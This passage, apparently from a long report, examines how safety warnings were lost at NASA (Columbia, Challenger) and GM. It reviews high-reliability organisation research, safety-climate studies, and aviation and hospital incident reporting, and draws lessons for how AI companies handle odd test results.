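In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece came off the same part of the tank. A photo analysis group recommended classifying this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before flying again. Managers had given that label to every earlier case they knew of, but this time they only asked for a study. They let the study's deadline slip until after Columbia was due back.

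While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. According to Spaceflight Now, the board counted three separate requests and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that somebody wanted pictures and spent much of 22 January trying to find out who, without success. The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003) reports that she then dropped the matter and did not raise it at her team's meetings.

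Ham was looking for whoever had requested the pictures, and one of the places she asked was the Mission Evaluation Room. Rodney Rocha, a senior structural engineer who wanted them, worked in that room (The New York Times, 2003). The two never connected, because the requests had gone through informal contacts and reached Ham without anyone's name attached. Ham said afterwards that she had never received a formal request, and Rocha said he regretted not speaking up at a management meeting.

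Ham's team was also inclined to think the pictures unnecessary. Meeting transcripts quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (2003) show that managers did not believe foam could break through the wing. An engineering team analysed the strike and, according to a NASA presentation on the case, cited high uncertainty but concluded that there was "no safety of flight issue".

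Boeing's engineers prepared three reports on the foam strike, with a total of 28 slides. Wadler (2013), in *Professional Issues Assessment 3*, an exercise drawn from a chapter by the information designer Edward Tufte, notes that the doubts were often in the lower-level bullet points, beneath the highlighted summaries. According to the title of the best-known slide, test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the predictions probably overstated the damage. The slide's last lines gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3. A manager who read only the title would not have known that the engineers were extrapolating from pieces 640 times smaller than the foam.

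Tufte, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, notes that both the accident board and a later review group considered slides a poor substitute for written technical reports. A report would have had room to explain why the size of the test pieces mattered. But slide software can't be the whole explanation, since NASA had reduced 18 pages on the O-rings to one chart years before PowerPoint existed. A written report with a reassuring summary could also have misled a busy manager.

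### The GM ignition switch: stalling as an inconvenience

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM linked the fault to at least 13 deaths. The company hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His team conducted over 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

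GM's engineers knew that the cars stalled but did not realise that the airbags also stopped working, so they treated the fault as a matter of "customer convenience" (Valukas report, quoted in GM Authority, 2014). That classification determined how urgently people worked on it. Nobody had told the engineers to consider airbag failure, so an engineer would reasonably ask whether a new switch was worth the money to prevent an occasional annoyance.

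Other departments also had relevant information. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that company lawyers failed to heed warnings that GM could be liable for punitive damages, and that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park. GM fitted a new switch from the 2007 models onward, and investigators struggled to explain why later cars did not stall. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* notes that they did not compare the old switch with the new one.

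*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a GM review committee that included engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would recognise when a problem in one part affected another. Having the right specialists on the committee did not help, presumably because the ignition switch problem was presented to them as an annoyance to fix.

The report also describes training material from 2008 in which GM told staff to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". A company has some reason to stop engineers from speculating in writing about legal conclusions, but a reader in another department may not recognise a "condition" as a hazard. Engineers had chosen the convenience label years before this material, so the training cannot explain the original mistake.

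Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said individuals had repeatedly "failed to disclose critical pieces of information", Michigan Public (2014) reported. GM dismissed 15 people. Barra also said the inquiry had found no conspiracy and no evidence that any employee had traded off safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report a corporate defence against criminal charges. It objected that Valukas had left out material showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect, and had not considered death and injury reports going back to 2004. Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, so the objection deserves some weight. If it is right, the problem was more that people at GM who could see the danger did not act than that nobody could see it.

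### Categories, form and authority

Safety signals got lost in these cases because of how people classified a problem, how they presented it, and who had the authority to act on it or pass it on.

| Accident | Category | Form | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Erosion counted as acceptable, so it generated no anomaly reports to Level II | An 18-page analysis became one chart without temperature | Thiokol's managers overruled its engineers, and Reinartz did not tell Level II |
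| Columbia | Foam loss counted as a repair issue | Doubts sat below reassuring titles | Requests for pictures reached Ham without a name attached |
| GM | Stalling counted as an inconvenience | Guidance discouraged plain words for hazards | Several groups each handled part of the problem |

The way problems were categorised probably did the most damage, because the categories lasted for years and made later losses of information look reasonable. Once a condition is classed as acceptable, a manager who shortens a report on it is doing the job properly. The evidence on the form of reports is strongest for Challenger, where the commission could compare the long and short versions, and weakest for GM. Authority mattered most on the night before Challenger's launch, when the people who disagreed were all on the same call and the engineers had made the warning as clear as they could.

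### Warnings that came to nothing

All of this evidence comes from disasters, and warnings are easier to see once the outcome is known. Sean O'Keefe, who ran NASA when Columbia was lost, said of his managers' decision, "Looking back on this, the clarity is there," as CBS News reported. At the time, the warnings were mixed in with many other facts that turned out not to matter.

The O-ring data link damage to cold much more strongly if one counts only the type of joint that failed on Challenger. The commission did this and found damage on three of 20 warm flights and all four cold ones. If one also counts the nozzle-joint damage in the commission's own list, ten of the 20 warm flights had damage. The cold flights still look worse, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 11, compared with one in 300 for the commission's version. Thiokol's engineers had reason to worry more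 about the joint that failed, because its backup was less reliable, but they had to make that argument without knowing that it would fail.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known losses of foam from one part of the tank had happened on Columbia, and the board at first thought NASA had missed an obvious trend. It then realised that Columbia had carried cameras on far more of its flights than most of the other shuttles had.

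As Perrow objected, inquiries also leave out the cases that ended safely. On the morning of Challenger's launch, one warning was ignored without causing harm. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice on the launch pad could damage the heat shield. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told colleagues to make sure NASA understood that it was not safe to launch. At the meeting, his vice president said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered hearing of a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. The warning weakened at each handover, much as Thiokol's had. The Rogers Commission found that ice did not cause the accident, and few people would have heard of either warning if the O-rings had held.

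A made-up example shows why the projects that did not end in disaster matter. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and that people ignored a warning in nine of those 10. If people also ignored warnings in half of the 990 safe projects, the disaster rate was 1.8% when they ignored a warning and 0.2% when they did not, a ninefold difference. But if they ignored warnings in 90% of the safe projects, the disaster rate was 1% whether or not they ignored a warning. An inquiry that studied only the 10 disasters would find nine ignored warnings in both scenarios.

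The objection weakens claims about how dangerous it is to lose a warning much more than it weakens the finding that warnings were lost. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985, six months before the accident, that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Even if both shuttles had landed safely, temperature would have disappeared from the Level I chart and Ham would have failed to find out who wanted the pictures.

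Feynman also partly supplied the missing comparison by examining parts of the shuttle that had not failed. He found the same gradual loosening of standards in the main engines as in the boosters, which suggests that such loosening is common and often harmless for a long time. He did not find it in the flight software, where a separate group tested each program as a sceptical customer would and treated any error as serious. The software staff worked in the same agency, with the same budget worries, and had kept their standards, although software may be easier to test repeatedly than a rocket.

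A better study would start from a complete list of anomalies, including those that came to nothing. Researchers who did not know the outcomes would trace how far each report travelled and how its wording changed, and only then look at which anomalies had been real hazards. An AI company could do this with its own test records. If the real hazards had stood out at the time, for example because a measurement exceeded the predicted maximum, as the 0.171 inches of erosion did, the company could require staff to report such signs to senior managers. If they had looked like the rest, it would need a way to check many anomalies with little effort.

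Checking also takes time and effort. After Columbia, NASA installed much better cameras, and on a 2006 flight of the shuttle Discovery they revealed so many marks and loose pieces that engineers were still clearing them on the sixth day, according to a news report that Tufte reproduces. But the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing had asked only for photographs. An organisation can grant many requests like that for each hazard it finds, but it can't grant as many requests to cancel a launch.

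## Field studies of organisations that catch small problems early

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that did dangerous work every day with hardly any serious accidents. Perrow had recently argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and leave little slack between one step and the next. The Berkeley researchers wanted to know how some such organisations avoided them. Their work became the theory of high-reliability organisations, and much of it concerns how people treat small signs of trouble.

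### How the researchers worked

The group chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that the group began with a one-day workshop on the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organisations felt they faced the same challenges. Formal interviews and questionnaires proved to be of little use, because writing good questions about an organisation requires knowing roughly how it works. The researchers therefore relied on long observation.

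*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the researchers followed the aircraft carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific to the South China Sea, and talked to sailors of all ranks. One researcher tried arranging aircraft on the crew's model of the flight deck and jammed it so badly that the crew would have had to push an aircraft into the sea if it had been the real deck.

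By the usual standards of management theory, an aircraft carrier should work badly, because almost the entire crew changes every forty months and half the officers leave each year. No two ships are quite alike, and nobody has written down how to run the whole operation.

Observers can see what people do, whereas the surveys of employee silence recorded only what people said they did. Observers have more trouble telling which habits matter. Roberts tells an apocryphal story about an American gun crew on the eve of the Second World War, in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that he was holding the horses. Roberts suspects that high-reliability organisations also have habits that have lost their purpose, and her team did not know enough of the organisations' history to spot them.

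### Practices on the flight deck and in the control room

When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable attached to an engine that absorbs the aircraft's momentum. The crew has to set four of these engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can tear off the hook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen on the channel that carries the settings, and two stations repeat them aloud. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had logged 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

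Each extra person in a reporting chain is another chance to lose a signal, but when many people hear the original, only one of them has to notice that something is wrong. If each of twelve listeners has a 30% chance of catching a wrong setting, and they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. The real chance may be lower, because all twelve would miss an error if they had all heard the same wrong aircraft type, and people who know that eleven others are listening may pay less attention. Still, the method is easy to copy. A tester at an AI company could post "3 odd runs in 400, cause unknown" where several teams will read it, as well as sending it to the team lead.

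Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck can stop flight operations without asking a superior, and in some circumstances must. According to Rochlin and colleagues, superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulate one who was right. In the inequality p × q × B > C from the research on silence, this rule raises q, the chance that speaking up leads to action, almost to 1 and lowers C, what the speaker stands to lose. For the tester with a 5% suspicion in the earlier example, a right to halt the work would make speaking up worthwhile once B, the possible harm, was more than 20 times C, instead of 100 times.

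Authority on an aircraft carrier also shifts with the situation. Decisions follow rank in routine periods. In emergencies and at the busiest times, Roberts writes, they pass to whoever has the relevant expertise, and managers step in only when they see something about to go wrong. This works only if people recognise that the situation is no longer routine. A weak signal often leaves that in doubt, as on the night before Challenger's launch, when nobody had declared an emergency.

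In Coutu's *Sense and Reliability*, a 2003 interview, the psychologist Karl Weick says that the rocket designer Wernher von Braun sent a bottle of champagne to an engineer who admitted he might have accidentally short-circuited a Redstone missile that went out of control in testing. The engineer was right, and his admission saved an expensive redesign. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of research by Weick and others, mentions a sailor whose superiors commended him for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded every aircraft on the ship. The sailor's case is better evidence of how an organisation treats bad news, because his report delayed everyone instead of saving money as the engineer's did.

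Weick also describes how nuclear plant operators respond to small surprises. They take note when an automatic system reacts unexpectedly, and before shutting down the air supply they check for pipes and valves that someone may have added since the plans were drawn. He contrasts them with the staff of Ford's recall office in the 1970s, who knew that the Pinto sometimes caught fire after low-speed collisions but saw no need for a recall because they could not find a "traceable cause". If people must know the cause of a problem before they act on it, they will not act on most weak signals.

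People on a carrier also have fairly well-aligned interests. Officers of the same rank compete for good ratings, but each benefits when the whole ship does well, and Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw anyone hoard information. In Crawford and Sobel's model, this corresponds to a small bias b.

Signals travelled well between people working on the same landing, but much less well from the ship to the people who set its schedule and budget. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy a "can-do" organisation that seldom admits to being unprepared until the problem is already serious. One carrier lost two weeks of training to cost-saving and had to finish preparing during a difficult exercise, at visibly higher risk. Roberts concedes that the project studied parts of larger organisations and did not establish how the safety of a part affected the whole. The evidence is therefore weaker for handovers between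 distant units, such as a test team and a board.

### Five principles of high reliability

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the field studies into five principles. The table matches each principle to the step in a signal's path that it mainly protects: detection, interpretation, transmission or priority setting. It relies partly on the summary in Dietterich (2018), *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*.

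| Principle | What people do | Step it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Report all mistakes, study near misses, and treat a long run without failures as a reason to look harder | Detection |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different training and consider several explanations | Interpretation |
| Sensitivity to operations | Have a small group watch the whole operation as it happens | Detection and interpretation |
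| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising and coping with surprises | Interpretation, and recovery when a signal is missed |
| Underspecification of structures | Let decisions move to whoever knows most, and send descriptions of anomalies widely | Transmission and priority setting |

In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe renamed the fifth principle "deference to expertise". The new name is clearer, but it leaves out a practice that Dietterich's summary includes, which is spreading news of an anomaly through the whole organisation in the hope that someone with the right knowledge will see it. That would have helped the three teams in the earlier example, who each had a finding too weak to report.

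Less obviously, resilience helps people interpret a signal. Weick gives the example of American paediatricians and radiologists, who rarely recognised child abuse until social workers joined their teams in the 1960s. Until then, he says, the doctors would not consider the possibility because they did not know what to do about it. Testers may similarly explain away an odd result if their company has no procedure for handling a model that might be unsafe in an unknown way.

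Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* adds that it is hard to stay worried about something that hardly ever happens. The principles also don't address too many alarms. An organisation that reports every mistake and circulates every anomaly could end up with as many alarms as the control room at Three Mile Island. Landing crews avoid this because experienced listeners know the normal routine well enough to ignore most of the chatter and react only to deviations.

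### Westrum's three types of organisation

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, classified organisations by how they handle information, especially how they treat people who bring bad news. The table summarises the 2004 version of his classification, from *A Typology of Organisational Cultures*.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Power | Rules and departments | The mission |
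| Messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibility | Avoided | Narrow | Shared |
| Links between units | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Apply the rules | Find out why |
| New ideas | Suppressed | Treated as a problem | Adopted |

The bureaucratic type deserves the most attention here because it can lose a signal without anyone being afraid or dishonest. Leon Ray received no reply to his memos about Challenger's joints, though nobody punished him for them. An AI company that forbids retaliation has ruled out one feature of the pathological type, but it may still neglect its messengers.

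Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim turned the typology into a questionnaire for software teams, described in their book *Accelerate* (2018). Respondents rate how much they agree, from 1 to 7, with statements about their team, such as that it does not punish people for delivering bad news. They collected more than 23,000 responses over four years and found that teams with generative cultures released software faster and more reliably.

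This suggests that openness to bad news need not slow a team down. However, the same people rated both their culture and their team's performance, so a satisfied employee may have scored both highly. The surveys on speaking up have the same weakness. The software surveys also measured outcomes that teams find out about quickly, such as failed updates and time to restore a service. A generative culture may help less with hazards that take years to become apparent.

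### Can a questionnaire predict accidents?

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that shape how people raise and treat safety concerns. Questionnaires measure how employees currently see their workplace's attitude to safety, which is narrower and is usually called safety climate. Employees might be asked, for example, whether managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard.

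In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies. The correlation between a workplace's safety climate score and its later injuries was about −0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation between injuries and later climate scores was slightly stronger, about −0.29. Past injuries therefore predicted survey answers at least as well as the answers predicted future injuries, perhaps because people who have seen a colleague hurt conclude that their employer does not care about safety.

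Another meta-analysis, *Workplace Safety* (2009) by Michael Christian and colleagues, found that accidents and injuries had a correlation of about −0.39 with a group's shared view of its safety climate, but only −0.14 with individuals' views. A company that surveys its staff should therefore pay more attention to team averages than to individual answers.

If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 means that 58 of every 100 workplaces with below-average climate scores will have more injuries than average, compared with 42 of every 100 with above-average scores. With a correlation of −0.39, the figures are 63 and 37. Climate scores can therefore suggest which teams need a closer look, but a good score doesn't show that a team is safe.

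Most of these studies counted injuries to individual workers, which may be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. BP took its falling injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, according to an independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker. Counts of reported errors can mislead in the other direction. The Field Guide cites a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led nursing units reported more errors because their nurses were more open about them.

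Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that their risks are acceptably low, and suggest safety culture as part of the evidence. A survey could add a little to that evidence, but employees who know that a regulator will read their answers have a reason to give favourable ones. A correlation of −0.24 also cannot support a claim as precise as the paper's illustrative limits for catastrophic risks, one of which is 1 in 100,000.

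People also tend to judge a culture by its outcomes. *Safety Culture* (2017), a handbook chapter, notes that people use the concept both to explain past accidents and to estimate the risk of future ones. In February 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of a foundation for safety in anaesthesia, notes that two crew members had failed to question their commander, and concludes that the submarine went from a high-reliability to a low-reliability culture "in a matter of hours". It seems more likely that the crew were already reluctant to question him and that nothing had yet exposed this. Calling a culture bad only because an accident happened does not explain the accident.

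### The critics

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on the American military's control of its nuclear weapons. Using declassified records and interviews, he found a series of near-accidents that outsiders had not known about. The military's control had looked like a clear success to them because there had been no accidental nuclear war.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which was the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

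The alarm was a safety measure, so adding safeguards had created a new way for things to go wrong. Sagan also argued that military units had strong reasons to avoid blame by hiding or playing down such events. If he is right, an organisation can have an excellent safety record while its warnings are being lost. A long record without a catastrophe is also limited evidence of safety, because a system with a 1% chance of disaster every year has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years without one.

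As the Navy's guests, the Berkeley researchers would have been better placed than Sagan to see daily practice but less likely to find what the Navy preferred to hide. They published the carrier study in a Navy journal, where they thanked their "gracious host".

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues criticised the research more broadly in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They objected that the researchers had chosen organisations for their good records, and that these organisations used stable, well-understood technology. They also argued that reliability is different from safety, since a system can cause an accident even when every part does exactly what its designers specified.

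Roberts accepts the first objection, writing that most research in the field still begins by choosing organisations that seem reliable. This is the reverse of the problem with accident inquiries. Researchers who visit only successful organisations will never find out whether some badly run ones also let junior staff stop work or have a dozen people listening to one channel. Two later critiques also question the research. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues that it oversimplifies the processes that undermine its own recommendations, and *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* finds a gap between theory and practice in air traffic control, one of the original success stories.

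The objection about stable technology applies only partly to the carriers. After 1946 the Navy replaced propeller aircraft with jets and straight decks with angled ones, and its crews had to learn the new procedures at sea. But they could usually tell at once when a landing had gone wrong. Air traffic controllers had room for error because their rules kept aircraft five miles apart. Developers racing to release AI models seldom have that much room, and they may not recognise a failure when they see one.

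### Does any of this transfer to AI developers?

Dietterich, a computer scientist, argues that organisations should use AI where mistakes could be catastrophic only if they can operate as high-reliability organisations. His example is the South Wales police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers can manage that error rate only when they have time to check each match, which they would not have when facing an armed suspect.

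Dietterich also suggests that AI systems should watch the people around them for signs of overconfidence or complacency, and be able to halt operations when they detect either. Unlike an employee, an automated monitor would not risk its career by raising a concern. But it would still produce false alarms, and managers might switch it off for that reason, as people do with oversensitive smoke alarms. Dietterich's note is a short statement of principle and does not test any of these ideas.

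Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI is not so new that its developers have to reinvent safety. They point out that familiar causes of disaster, such as constant haste and hostility to bad news, are common in technology companies. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Most of the paper's cases are failures like this one, so they have the same weakness as accident inquiries.

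Their best evidence that the lessons can transfer is site reliability engineering, a practice large technology companies use to keep online services running. Managers set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of downtime. A team that uses up its budget has to delay new features. Executives can overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

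Kroll and colleagues argue that the error budget works because leaders commit to it before anyone knows which launch it will delay. A tester's right to object is weaker if executives can decide each time whether to honour it. But downtime is easy to measure and quickly costs a company money. A company cannot set a budget for a fault it has not thought of, and the harm from such a fault may fall on people outside the company.

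The main argument against copying high-reliability practices in AI development is that researchers often do not know how a new model might fail. People in aviation and medicine mostly know how things go wrong, so their checklists can list the right checks. A checklist copied from a cockpit could direct AI researchers' attention to the wrong things. Staff would soon notice that it caught nothing useful and begin to skip steps, while executives and regulators took its existence as a sign of safety. Skipping steps could then become another case of the normalisation of deviance.

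Kroll and colleagues warn that an organisation cannot install a safety culture the way it installs software, and that documentation can become an expensive ritual. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine. They are less convincing when they treat surprising behaviour in AI as no different from surprises in other complex software, because a new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, while a database update rarely has that effect.

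The contrast with older industries is also less sharp than the objection implies. According to Traficom, staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant reminded themselves that they had not yet seen or worked out every way it could fail. High-reliability organisations need to be preoccupied with failure because their checklists are incomplete.

Some practices depend much more than others on knowing what failure looks like. The carrier's listeners can catch a wrong setting because they know what it should be, and AI testers often have no equivalent knowledge. But a company does not need a list of possible failures to protect people who stop a test, to thank someone for reporting their own mistake, or to let several teams read the original note. These three practices are the most promising to copy, although no field study has shown that they reduce serious accidents at an AI company.

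A company could test whether its practices work or are only rituals by borrowing another habit from software engineers, who deliberately cause faults in live systems to see how well the systems recover. With the knowledge of one or two senior people, it could plant an ambiguous result in a model's test records, then track who hears about it and what the last person is told. It would have to do this rarely and reveal it quickly, because testers who suspect that an odd result is a drill may stop taking real ones seriously.

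## Incident reporting systems and trials of structured handovers

Researchers who observed aircraft carrier crews could describe good habits but could not count lost warnings. Incident reporting systems, in which staff record mistakes and near misses for others to study, make it possible to count some of them. Hospitals have also tested new ways of handing over patients between shifts, and these tests are the closest thing to a direct trial of how to preserve a signal.

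### One report through NASA's system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

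The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA helps to fund, followed in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned route because a chart was confusing. The pilot can report this to ASRS online or by post, as can controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out:

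- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The case involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the event, or of learning about it.

Two analysts read the report within five working days. According to NASA (2021), each has at least ten years' experience in a field such as flying or air traffic control. They decide how urgent the report is and combine it with any others about the same event, so a pilot's account and a controller's can end up in one record. The three teams in the earlier example had nobody to do this.

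An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. Staff then return the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and address, which the pilot keeps as proof of filing. They eventually destroy the original report. Even without the name, an unusual aircraft or route could identify someone, so the analysts decide case by case what else to remove and try to keep whatever matters for safety.

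If the hazard is still there, ASRS sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, near the Gipper radio beacon. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the loop. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting the charts. NASA's *Program Outputs* points out that ASRS has no operational authority, so it could not have ordered the correction.

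ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or only about one for every 250 reports. Experienced people decide which reports lead to alerts after reading what the reporter wrote. Many of the other reports go into a public database, and some appear in the newsletter, which people read more than 1.5 million times a year.

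### Why an agency that cannot punish runs it

The FAA gave the job to NASA because it expected that its own power to punish would stop people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by AOPA, an American pilots' association. NASA cannot suspend anyone's certificate, which lowers C, the term in the earlier inequality for what a person loses by speaking up. The FAA's promise not to penalise the pilot can make C negative, so that a pilot who has made an honest mistake is better off reporting it.

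The promise probably also affects what people report. Pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting their own violations, but a mechanic who is merely uneasy about a part has no penalty to avoid. If so, ASRS receives more reports of slips than of vague worries.

Confidential reports also provide information that accident investigations often lack. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* notes that crew members may not survive an accident, and that those who do have strong reasons not to admit an error. There are many more incidents than accidents to study, and the people involved in incidents survive.

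NASA credits ASRS with helping bring about several safety measures, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments such as landing. It is harder to establish whether ASRS has reduced accidents, because aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same 50 years. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. The number of reports also does not show what share of incidents people report.

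### What hospital systems miss

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had doctors identify cases of harm among hospital patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each one. All 189 hospitals had an incident reporting system, and these systems had captured 14% of the cases, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious cases, which ended in death or permanent disability.

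Administrators believed that in 62% of all cases, staff had not seen anything to report. Often there was no obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time. HHS OIG found that staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 cases related to catheters. Unlike a fall, an infection develops over days and may look like part of the illness. Some administrators worried that this led them to put too much effort into preventing falls and too little into problems such as blood clots.

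Fear is missing from these explanations, although it was prominent in the surveys of employee silence. This may be because the investigators asked administrators, who may not know that nurses are afraid to report, or may not want to tell a government inspector.

Of the 40 cases that staff did report, 11 went into a single department's system, such as an infection log. The staff responsible for safety across the hospital usually learned of these only from periodic summaries. In one example of structural secrecy, a nurse recorded a pressure ulcer as the rules required, but the entry didn't reach them until the end of the month.

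HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), it counted events captured by any surveillance system, not only those in staff reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals missed 49% of 266 cases and captured 35%, and the rest were unclear.

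TechTarget calls the drop from 86% to 49% an improvement, while HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* describes the new results as similar to the old ones. HHS OIG's reading seems safer because the hospitals caught most of these cases by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients, so staff may be reporting no more than before.

As in 2012, the most common reason for missing a case was that staff did not consider it harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* adds that 20% of the missed cases were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease. Several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death. For just 8% of the missed cases, hospital staff accepted that they should have captured the event, so better compliance with the existing rules would have changed little.

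Capturing an event also did not guarantee that anyone learned from it. Of the 48 captured cases for which HHS OIG could tell what the hospital did next, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11 of those investigations. If those cases were typical, only about 8% of all harm events led to an improvement (35% were captured, 35% of those were investigated, and 65% of the investigations were followed by a change). The handover from hospitals to the authorities was no better. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals should have passed on 15 of the captured cases but passed on only five.

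Macrae, who studied the warnings at Mid Staffordshire, later criticised hospitals for collecting incident reports and learning little from them. These figures support his criticism. A hospital that doubled the number of reports without hiring anyone to investigate them might only increase the number waiting to be investigated.

### When more reports are good news

A hospital can't judge its safety by counting error reports, because well-led wards may report more of their errors, as Edmondson found in 1996. If one ward makes 40 errors a month and reports 14% of them, it files about six reports. If another makes 20 and reports 60%, it files 12 and looks twice as dangerous, though it makes half as many errors. A manager who rewarded low counts would encourage the safer ward to report fewer of its errors.

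Falling numbers are just as hard to interpret. In 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw a drop in reports to its own programme for aviation staff. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or that fewer people might be taking part. AIN thought the second explanation more likely, because reports to ASRS had stayed high.

An organisation can tell these explanations apart by looking for problems independently of the reports, as HHS OIG's doctors did. An AI company could have reviewers read a random sample of test logs, mark every odd run, and check what percentage of those runs the testers had reported. The company would learn more from that percentage than from the number of reports.

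### I-PASS, a method for handing over patients

Junior doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift. I-PASS is a method for doing this, named after its five parts. The table shows what each part covers and what a tester at an AI company might write for that part about the 400 test runs.

| Part | In a hospital | In the example of the 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | "Severity unknown, could be serious" |
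| Patient summary | What has happened and the current plan | "3 odd runs in 400, cause unknown, some logs missing", with the logs attached |
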